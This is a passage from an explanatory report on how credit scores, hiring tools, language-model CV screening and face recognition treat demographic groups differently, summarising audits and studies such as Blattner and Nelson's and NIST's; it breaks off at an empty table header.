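Some files are much less informative than others. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for those with a serious default on record. The score also worked better for people who had held a mortgage. Minority and low-income applicants more often had the less informative kind of file in each case. Minority applicants, for example, were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default.

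To find out how much of the gap this explains, the researchers sorted applicants into nine types of file. They divided the files into thin ones (fewer than nine accounts ever, or less than ten years of history), thick ones with a mortgage and thick ones without, and split each group by whether the person had no past default, a mild one or a severe one. If each type of file were equally informative for both groups, and only the mix of types differed, the gap in AUC between minority and other applicants would be 0.025. The whole gap in this sample was 0.054, so the mix accounts for 46 per cent of it. Across the comparisons by race and by income, the figure was between 46 and 53 per cent.

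This is an accounting exercise, as the researchers acknowledge, and it doesn't prove that thicker files would close half the gap. People with one account may differ from people with 12 in ways the file doesn't record, and giving them 11 more accounts would not make them equally predictable.

The other half of the gap was mostly among people with clean files, so the scores were worse at predicting a *first* default for minority and low-income applicants. Payday lenders often don't report to the main bureaus, so Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records from a specialist bureau, but the gap didn't narrow. They suspect that unstable incomes are the cause. Earlier research had found that recessions hit the earnings of minority and low-income workers harder, and someone with no savings may default after losing a job, however careful they were before. Their own evidence for this is only suggestive,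 and they did not have bank-account data, which might reveal an unstable income before a missed payment.

### What a more precise score would change

A lender also has other information, such as the size of the deposit and the applicant's debts relative to income, which might make up for a noisy credit score. To find out, Blattner and Nelson built a mathematical model of a lender who combines the two sources. It extends the theory of noisy test scores:

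estimate of risk = (h₀ × group average + h₁ × credit score + h₂ × other information) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)

Here the score and the other information are on the same scale as the risk. The weights h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the two sources, where precision is one divided by the variance of the source's noise. h₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike.

To estimate these weights, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often borrowers who barely qualified for a loan defaulted. If they default about as often as a lender's average borrower, the lender can't be telling good risks from bad ones very well. Lenders don't record who barely qualified, so the researchers relied on the timing of bank exams. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, officials examine at fixed intervals whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an exam.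 The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the default rate among these borrowers is 30 per cent.

The real rates at the margin were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others, close enough that the researchers found no sign of lenders holding minority applicants to a stricter standard.

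They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in the credit score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. The variance is therefore nearly five times as large, and a lender who knew this would give the score only about a fifth as much weight for these applicants. Unlike the AUC, the estimate also accounts for how much risk varies within each group. Applicants who are all about equally risky are hard to rank with any score, and the model found less variation in risk among minority and low-income applicants.

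Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which the score was as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. Lenders initially approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and over 50 per cent of others. Equal precision raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer mistaken rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

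The paper's abstract reports the reduction of about half for "disadvantaged groups" in general, but approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Better information also helped lenders identify bad risks in this group whom they had been approving by mistake, and rejecting them nearly offset the new approvals. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because the bank exams had a weaker effect on lending to this group.

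In another simulation, lenders saw only the credit score, and the gap between the groups in mistaken rejections grew. Lenders' other information had been partly making up for the noisy scores, which is a reason to worry about automated systems that rely on the score alone.

These simulations rest on strong assumptions: risk and noise both follow bell curves, competition leaves lenders with no profit, a default always costs 40 per cent of the loan, and the same people apply as before. They also ignore interest rates. The evidence from bank exams comes from people refinancing mortgages in poorer areas, so first-time buyers may differ. No one knows how to make the scores equally precise. If unstable incomes cause much of the noise, better credit files may never make them so, and 8 points is then closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

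People with uninformative files get fewer loans, so their files stay uninformative. Blattner and Nelson call this feedback loop credit score hysteresis. They did not measure it, and any simulation that leaves people's files unchanged would omit it.

### Telling the model an applicant's sex or race

Separate models did little to improve the accuracy of mortgage scores, but a study of gender found that withholding it from a model greatly increases discrimination. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) used public data from Home Credit, a global consumer lender, to simulate the same business under three kinds of law. The first, as in Singapore, lets a lender collect applicants' gender and use it in its model. The second, as in the European Union, lets the lender collect gender but not use it to decide on individuals. The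 third, as in the United States, forbids both collecting and using it.

Ovchinnikov explains the mechanism in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. Suppose women with three years of work experience repay as reliably as men with five, and the lender wants borrowers at least that reliable. Most past borrowers are men. A model that isn't given applicants' gender learns to require five years from everyone, so it rejects women with three or four years who would have repaid reliably enough.

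In the simulation, a ban on using gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and lowered profits by about 0.25 per cent. A lender that may collect data on gender but not use it in decisions can rebalance its training set by dropping some men or duplicating some women. This reduced discrimination at some cost, because the rebalanced model also approved more men who then defaulted. Another option is to guess each applicant's gender from the other inputs, with a model trained in a country where the lender may collect it. The guesses were up to 91 per cent accurate, so the other inputs largely revealed gender despite the ban. Using the guesses removed almost 70 per cent of the discrimination and slightly increased profits.

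The figure of 2.8 is a multiple, so it doesn't show how large the gap was to begin with. It also compares how often approved women and approved men repaid, and Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* why such comparisons can mislead. If a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent, and most women are at 2 per cent while most men are at 8, approved women will repay more often even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

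Kelley and colleagues measured something different from Blattner and Nelson, which explains most of the apparent conflict. Suppose women repay 3 percentage points more often than men with the same file. A model that learns this raises all women's scores together. More women clear the cutoff, but their order among themselves stays the same, so the AUC for women does not change. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) found this pattern in a European bank's car loans. Removing gender left the model's accuracy unchanged but altered the proportions of women and men the bank would accept.

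Coots and colleagues found it again in a recent audit of an American online lender, where leaving out race and gender did not harm every disadvantaged group. They had all the inputs to the lender's model and the repayments on 79,251 personal loans from 2019. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. The lender had therefore charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

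The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on its inputs, without race or gender. This model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error. This change would raise approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black applicants. The audit covered the pricing of loans the company made, so it could not detect unfair refusals. It also relied on names and addresses to guess borrowers' race and gender.

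Noise may also cause these errors. As Khani and Liang described, it pulls predictions towards the overall average, so a riskier group looks safer than it is and a safer group looks riskier. Blattner and Nelson's simulations of credit scores produced the same effect. A noisy score can therefore give a disadvantaged group loans that are, on average, slightly too cheap for their risk, while lenders turn away many of its members who would have repaid. Adding race to the model changes the average but does little to help a lender identify those members.

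One result fits this account less well. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) describes a study conducted with a bank in the Dominican Republic, covering 20,000 low-income people, half of them women. When the researchers trained a model on women's repayments alone, 93 per cent of the women got more credit than under a model trained on both men and women. The joint model already used gender as an input, so repayment histories may have meant something different for women there. However, the decisions to lend more were more accurate only if the women could repay the larger loans.

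### Rent, bank accounts and other new records

If the problem is that credit files contain too little information, the obvious remedy is to add more. Zhao and Cochran (2025) report the most detailed recent test of this in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, written for the American non-profit FinRegLab. They matched credit bureau files with the same people's bank account records, which show income, savings and spending. They compared each model's predictions with what happened on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The approval rates below are for a cautious lender that accepts a predicted risk of up to 3 per cent.

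| Model | Inputs | AUC | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Credit bureau | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression | Credit bureau and bank account | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning | Credit bureau | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning | Credit bureau and bank account | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Bank-account data improved the predictions, but by much less than a better type of model did. Using both improved accuracy for every income, racial and credit-history group the researchers examined. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that more advanced models left the gap between groups about the same size, because a better model can improve accuracy for every group without improving it more for the worst-served group.

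These small gains are averages over people who mostly had good files already. Very few people in the data had little or no credit history, and the sample leaned towards higher incomes and good scores, so Zhao and Cochran could not give precise estimates for the people whom bank-account data should help most. They expect that the benefit would be larger for them. That is plausible, since a first useful fact about a person adds more than a fiftieth, but their study doesn't test it. (Two large lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, supported the work.)

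There is less evidence on rent. American credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, and Black households occupy 19 per cent of rented homes but 8 per cent of owner-occupied ones, according to Tucker's figures. A tenant's score may not reflect even 20 years of paying on time. Tenants can have their payments reported, but one service charges them $5 a month, many small landlords don't take part, and neither the bureaus nor the lenders have to consider the data. Lawmakers could make reporting compulsory, but Tucker warns that this might raise rents, and that nobody knows how much it would improve the accuracy of scores or reduce racial gaps. Some tenants would be worse off, because a full record of rent includes the months they paid late.

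### Surveillance and new proxies

Collecting more data about people with thin credit files means watching poor people more closely than others. *Privacy Poverty and Big Data*, a law review article that reports a national telephone survey of Americans, accepts that such data could give poor people access to more opportunities, but companies could also use it to prey on them or shut them out. The article adds that systems increasingly hold people responsible for the behaviour of others in their networks, which may hurt the poor most. Tucker mentions one such case, in which US officials searched public housing data for citizens who lived with undocumented immigrants so they could evict the whole household.

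New inputs can also be proxies. Bank statements may reveal a person's neighbourhood, religious donations or money sent to relatives abroad, and even having a rent record is correlated with race. Barocas proposed a sensible test, which is whether the input helps tell people apart *within* each group. A record of rent paid on time could pass because it distinguishes reliable tenants from unreliable ones, but an input that only distinguishes tenants from owners would fail.

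To address the worry about surveillance, Tucker limits the proposal to predictions that benefit the person concerned and exempts people who deliberately leave no data. The first limit is hard to apply to credit, because lenders use bank statements to refuse some applicants as well as to approve others. The exemption is even harder to apply, because a lender sees only the gap in the file and cannot tell a person who avoids banks on principle from one no bank would accept. If sharing is voluntary, applicants with healthy accounts have the most reason to agree, and lenders may come to treat a refusal to share as a bad sign.

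## Tests of hiring tools: replayed decisions, altered applications and one abandoned system

An employer learns almost nothing about the people it rejects, whereas a credit bureau can usually see how a rejected borrower handled other debts. Few employers share the records they do have with outsiders. Researchers have therefore run one firm's old applications through new models, or given a hiring tool two versions of the same application and compared the results. The most famous case comes from what a few people told a reporter, not from either kind of test.

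### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had started building software in 2014 to pick out its best job applicants. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job type and location. They trained the models on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The models learned how much weight to give some 50,000 terms, and the tool rated each candidate from one to five stars.

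By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool did not rate men and women neutrally for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills, because most applicants for these jobs listed them. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but other words could still have acted as proxies for sex. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team working on the tool.

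Most of this comes from five people who spoke anonymously, and the detail about verbs comes from only one of them. They said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin's article is evidence that such a fault can arise unintentionally, but it gives no error rates or count of the women affected, so readers cannot tell from it how much harm the fault did.

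The cause of the discrimination is also unclear, because Dastin does not say what label the models learned to predict, and different labels would imply different causes. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool which looks for CVs like those in its training set is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That is true if the models rewarded resemblance to past CVs, in which case a rare term would count against an applicant even if recruiters had always treated women fairly.

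Suppose the label was "was hired", and the training set had 1,000 CVs, 50 of which contained the word "women's". If recruiters hired 5 of these 50 and 95 of the other 950, the hiring rate is 10 per cent in both groups and the word doesn't help predict hiring, however few women there are. If they hired 2 of the 50, the model learns to score CVs with the word lower. Recruiters may have passed over good women, which would be label bias. But even with fair recruiters, two or fewer hires would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and a model with 50,000 terms is likely to learn some chance patterns like this. Such an error would be variance, which more CVs from women would reduce. The penalty looks the same in both cases, and distinguishing them requires the labels and the training records.

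Weak inputs were probably part of the problem too. A skill that nearly every applicant lists can't distinguish between applicants, which leaves a model to rely on things like the choice of verbs. Dastin's sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random. Amazon would therefore have had good reason to abandon it even if it had treated men and women alike.

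### A model that gives credit for uncertainty

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used a large American company's records to test a way to break the feedback loop that selective labels create. The records covered 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the basis of their CVs, and 10 per cent of the interviews they granted led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants but under 5 per cent of hires.

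Li and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept a job offer. Its inputs included education, work history, race and sex. Its AUC was 0.64, so it predicted hiring only modestly well. They then replayed the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019 in batches of 100. The model picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired, and the researchers retrained it after each batch.

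Their second model started from the same estimates but added a bonus:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

The uncertainty is large for people whose combination of inputs is rare in the training set. Adding 1.96 times the uncertainty to an applicant's estimated score gives roughly the top of a 95 per cent confidence range, so the model ranks applicants by how good they might plausibly be. Computer scientists call this an upper confidence bound method. It is a form of exploration that gives the most extra credit to applicants with the least certain estimates, instead of choosing some applicants at random.

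A simplified example shows why the bonus is temporary. Suppose the firm has interviewed 900 economics graduates and hired 90 (10 per cent), and has interviewed 25 theatre graduates and hired 2 (8 per cent). The first model ranks the economist higher. The uncertainty is about 1 percentage point for economists and 5.4 points for theatre graduates. The second model adds about twice the uncertainty to each hiring rate, giving scores of 12 and 18.6 per cent, and selects the theatre graduate for interview. If the firm eventually interviews a total of 400 theatre graduates and still hires 8 per cent, their score falls to 10.7 per cent and the economist is ahead again. Li and colleagues' formula calculates the uncertainty from all the inputs at once, so a person can get a bonus for an unusual career as well as for belonging to a small group.

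In the replay, each model chose as many people per month as the recruiters had.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The ordinary model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled that share. Black and Hispanic applicants got only slightly larger bonuses on average. The AUC was 0.64, so many applicants probably had similar estimates, and a small bonus could move one ahead of many others.

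### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The last column of the table includes people the firm never interviewed, so it is another case of selective labels. Li and colleagues estimated the column's outcomes in three ways.

The simplest approach was to look only at people the firm did interview. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters and compared its rankings with those of the ordinary model. Where the two disagreed, the firm had hired 5 to 8 per cent of the people the imitation ranked higher and 17 to 20 per cent of those the ordinary model ranked higher. The exploring model also did much better than the imitation. But this comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, whose main contribution could have been rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview stage.

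The figures in the table come from a second method, a standard correction that weights each interviewed person by one divided by their chance of getting an interview. This works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider that plausible, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the firm's software reduced each CV to standard fields. The recruiters did have a little more information than the model, such as the name of an applicant's university instead of only its broad ranking.

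The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, which let the researchers check that assumption. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. The researchers also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Among them, people with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. Those with high scores from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high scores from the ordinary model were less likely to be.

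All three methods suggest that both models would have chosen better than the recruiters, but the 27 per cent estimate for the exploring model is less certain than a single figure implies. The firm interviewed 2,275 people in the test period, about 210 of them Black or Hispanic, while the model would have interviewed about 550 Black or Hispanic applicants. The firm never interviewed well over 300 of those 550, so their outcomes are inferred from the few similar applicants it did interview. The 5-point difference between the two models isn't statistically reliable, so the study doesn't show whether exploration worsens the firm's choices in the short run.

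The exploring model could learn only from people the firm had interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five of them, it learned only from those five, so the bonuses it gave theatre graduates stayed high for longer than they would have in live use. That may be one reason the share of Black and Hispanic people it chose did not fall over the 16 months, although Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these applicants did well enough for the model to keep choosing them.

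To see how the models would learn over a longer period, the researchers simulated a steady improvement in Black applicants' chances of being hired. The exploring model detected it quickly. The ordinary model took much longer because it rarely selected Black applicants and so had little new evidence about them. When the researchers simulated a decline instead, the exploring model came to choose far fewer minority applicants.

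### Quotas, blinding and the choice of label

Li and colleagues also added a quota to the ordinary model, so that the people it selected from each batch of 100 applicants reflected the mix of those who applied. Only about 10 per cent of the people it selected would have been hired, no better than under the recruiters. The quota forced the model to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, however many strong ones there were. A less rigid quota, applied over a whole year, might have done better.

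Giving a model people's race and sex is legally risky, so the researchers removed both from the exploring model. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still higher than among the applicants recruiters chose, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent and the white share fell from 33 to 23. The model had previously given Asian applicants small bonuses because most applicants were Asian. Without that information, their less common educational and work histories made them look more unusual. The model also had to give everyone the same credit for attending a highly ranked university, whereas before it had given Asian applicants the least.

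A deeper limit is that the label "hired by this firm" reflects the firm's own judgement, so both models would learn any bias in it. The researchers would have liked to use job performance, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating. Among these, people whom the recruiters had been keen to interview tended to do slightly worse at work, while people whom the models scored higher tended to do slightly better. Li and colleagues warn that these cases are too few and too unusual to support strong conclusions. The models differed more when the label was changed to receiving an offer, whether or not the applicant accepted it. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the ordinary model's interviewees fell below 2 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for the exploring model.

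Even with these limits, the study provides evidence that the controlled experiments lacked, because a real firm's past choices shaped its records. Li and colleagues found that a model could choose far more people from a rarely hired group with little or no estimated loss. They can't tell how much of the ordinary model's behaviour came from having too few cases and how much from biased hiring decisions. The benefit may shrink if the method spreads, because other firms would then compete for the same overlooked candidates.

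### A bookshelf in the background

Most outsiders have no access to a firm's hiring records, and candidates may never know that software has assessed them. Some candidates, though, have sued the software company Workday over its screening tools. An outsider can still test a commercial product by changing one detail of an application. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested a Munich start-up's product this way in 2021. The company said its software analysed applicants' voice, language, gestures and facial expressions on video to produce a personality profile.

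The journalists made several hundred clips. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. In others, video producers altered recordings of a varied group of test subjects. Each comparison changed a single factor. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* identifies the company as Retorio and reports whether some of the scores rose or fell.

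| Change to the video | Change in the personality scores |
|---|---|
| Actress puts on glasses | Less conscientious |
| Actress puts on a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf behind an Asian test subject | Much more conscientious, less neurotic |
| Darker picture of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |

Changing the sound made little difference, although the product supposedly analysed speech as well. Retorio replied that an interviewer would also take such factors into account. Interviewers may well do so, but that is a poor defence of a personality test, because sitting in front of a bookshelf does not make a person more conscientious.

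### One CV, two file formats

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports a more systematic test of two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality from written applications. The researchers collected CVs and LinkedIn profiles from 94 people, used the products to score different versions of each person's application, and calculated the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 means none. According to a standard textbook on psychological testing, 0.90 is the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

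| Product | Versions compared | Lowest correlation for any trait | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humantic AI | Word file and PDF | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Crystal | Plain text and PDF | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Crystal | CV and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Humantic AI | CV with and without a link to LinkedIn | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Humantic AI's results changed so much because, when a CV contained both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, the product stored the connection and afterwards ignored the CV's contents. It once connected an applicant's profile to a referee's email address. The researchers could also change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a connected CV that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". They had to score some versions four months apart, but rescoring identical CVs after a month gave nearly the same results, so time probably explains little of the difference.

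These correlations limit how much an employer can learn about a person from the scores. If two versions of a test measure the same trait with independent errors of equal size, the correlation between them equals w, the reliability of the test. For dominance, one of Crystal's traits, the correlation between scores from CVs and from LinkedIn profiles was 0.23. At most 23 per cent of the variation in these scores would then reflect people's actual dominance, and an employer should give them little weight. A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is useful for hiring, because a test can consistently measure something irrelevant to the job, such as an accountant's shoe size.

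### When an unstable score is also discriminatory

A score that changes with the file format is faulty, but it does not necessarily discriminate. If people in every group are equally likely to send a PDF, the error harms some individuals in each group at random. A tool that took ten points off every woman's score would discriminate, even though each woman would get the same result every time.

An irrelevant detail that affects scores causes a gap between groups if it is more common in one of them. Suppose a bookshelf adds 5 points to a score, and 40 per cent of applicants from one group and 20 per cent from another have one behind them. The average gap is then 5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1 point. Headscarves differ much more in frequency between religious groups, so the same effect on the score would cause a larger gap. In the Bavarian test, though, the actress scored lower on neuroticism when she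 wore a headscarf, which most employers would count in her favour. Finding out whether video tools harm Muslim women would require tests on many people and knowledge of how employers use the scores.

Instability also does more harm to a group whose scores are noisier, as in the theory of statistical discrimination. Rhea and colleagues found hints of this, but in no consistent direction. When they changed the file format, two of Crystal's traits fell below the 0.90 standard for women but not for the whole sample. When they scored LinkedIn profiles again after eight to ten months, Crystal's results were especially unstable for men. These comparisons included only 33 women and 53 men. The participants were 26 years old on average and only 3 per cent were Black, so the audit provides little evidence about many of the groups that discrimination law protects.

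The researchers chose not to assess discrimination because they did not know which personality profiles employers wanted or what cutoffs they used. They also could not determine what caused the instability. Neither company publishes its training data or explains how it collected the data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data represent the people the products are used to assess.

### Changing the name on a CV

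Employers can now use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to read CVs and recommend whether to interview each applicant. Researchers test these models with a method economists developed for human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names and found that white-sounding names got more replies than Black-sounding names. Wilson and Caliskan tested language models that matched CVs to job descriptions in this way in 2024, and found that the models mostly favoured names associated with white people.

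Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, reports how thirteen models responded to pairs of applications that differed only in the name. Its measure is the percentage of men for whom a model said yes minus the percentage of women for whom it did.

| Model | Gap in favour of men |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 |
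| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash are too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, was the only one of the thirteen that significantly favoured men, and the only one that favoured white applicants. It said yes to the man and no to the woman in 1,750 pairs, and the reverse in 827. These counts and the gap of 1.92 points imply about 48,000 pairs, so the model gave both applicants the same answer about 95 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 points is small for any one applicant, but it can affect many people if thousands of employers use the same model.

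A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical CVs and were up to three times as likely to hire the women, yet recommended paying them less. Some models suggested paying a woman about 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man. An audit that tested only hiring decisions would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the pay gap.

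A test's results also depend on which CVs it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares CVs with names to an otherwise identical CV without one. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant lower whenever the CV had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman, and whether it suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. A version of Claude rated a well-qualified applicant higher when the CV had a man's or a woman's name. A test that compared only men with women could have missed both effects. The effects may have little to do with discrimination, since a CV without a name is unusual.

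Some of the published gaps may result from how the tests were designed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who specified their analysis in advance and changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons passed the stricter significance threshold that researchers use when they make many comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would make about two of the 36 look significant. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did. The paper also summarises earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that models favoured white women in hiring and pay, and another found that they gave worse advice to women and members of racial minorities.

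An average gap of zero can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly one million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly with the name, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, changing the name shifted decisions in both directions and did not consistently hurt one group. Suppose a change of name turns five rejections into offers and five offers into rejections. The hiring rate stays the same, so an ordinary audit finds nothing, but an irrelevant fact has changed the results of ten people.

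### What a change of name can't explain

If only the name changes and the answers reliably differ, the name caused the difference. The test doesn't show why the model responds to names this way. The text it first learned from may link some names with certain jobs, or contain too little about some groups. Alignment, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour, may also contribute, and the wording of the question matters too. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model can't separate these causes, because that would require changing the training data and training the model again, as Ceccon and colleagues did with much smaller models.

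The reversals count against the simplest explanation, that a model always copies the prejudices in its training text. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that models which favoured women more also tended to favour Black applicants more, and suggests that alignment pushed both preferences in the same direction. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a correlation across thirteen models that also differ in age, size and training data.

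Name tests also miss a common way that an uninformative CV can disadvantage a group, because they change only the name, while real applicants from different groups also differ in their universities, employers and career gaps. Removing the name doesn't solve this or even hide an applicant's group. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of CVs after identifying details were removed. The hypothetical firm at the start, which judged applicants only by grades and an interview, would pass a name test perfectly and still reject far more of the good applicants in group B than in group A.

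## Audits of face recognition: error rates by group and the role of training images

Face recognition is easier to audit than hiring tools. Auditors know who is in each test photograph, so they can measure error rates for each group, but they rarely know which job applicants would have done well in the job. Explaining why error rates differ between groups is harder, since outsiders seldom see the images a company used to train its system.

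### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs, each labeled with the person's identity. They do not specify which parts of a face to measure. Training adjusts the network until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

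To compare two photographs, the system calculates how similar their lists are. One common measure is the cosine similarity:

similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would call the first pair a match and reject the second.

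A false match (a false positive) occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and a miss (a false negative) occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn to tell those faces apart. If so, it gives different members of the group similar lists of numbers, and a threshold that works for everyone else produces many false matches among them.

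### Why false matches matter most in a police search

A police search can compare a face with millions of photographs, far more than the single comparison needed to unlock a phone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), British police make about 25,000 searches a month of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken at police stations. If photographs of two different people falsely match once in a billion comparisons, a search of 19 million photographs has about a 2 per cent chance of producing a false match. If they falsely match once in 10 million comparisons, a search produces about two false matches on average.

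Missed matches and false matches also have different consequences. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* that when a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner usually needs only to try again, while a false match in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. In a police search, a missed match means losing a lead, but a false match can make a suspect of someone who was nowhere near the crime and whose photograph the police hold only because of an earlier arrest.

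### The early audits

The most famous audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female, rather than products that match faces. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin type. The products misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of the darker-skinned women, but less than 1 per cent of the lighter-skinned men.

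In 2019, NIST reported tests of 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while the rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. False matches were more common for people from East Asia and Africa than for Europeans, and for women than for men.

Both audits tested products that the companies have since replaced, but NIST still tests new algorithms. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people match falsely overall, then compares the false match rates for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Both people in a pair come from the same group, which makes the test harder than one with random pairs. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,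 persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the most accurate algorithms had changed but the differences between groups remained.

### The algorithm behind the British police database

The most detailed recent figures come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. It describes a test of the algorithm that police use to search the national database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product.

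The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a picture of the volunteer, and with no threshold the algorithm ranked that picture first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was a false match.

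| Threshold | Right person found | False match: Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
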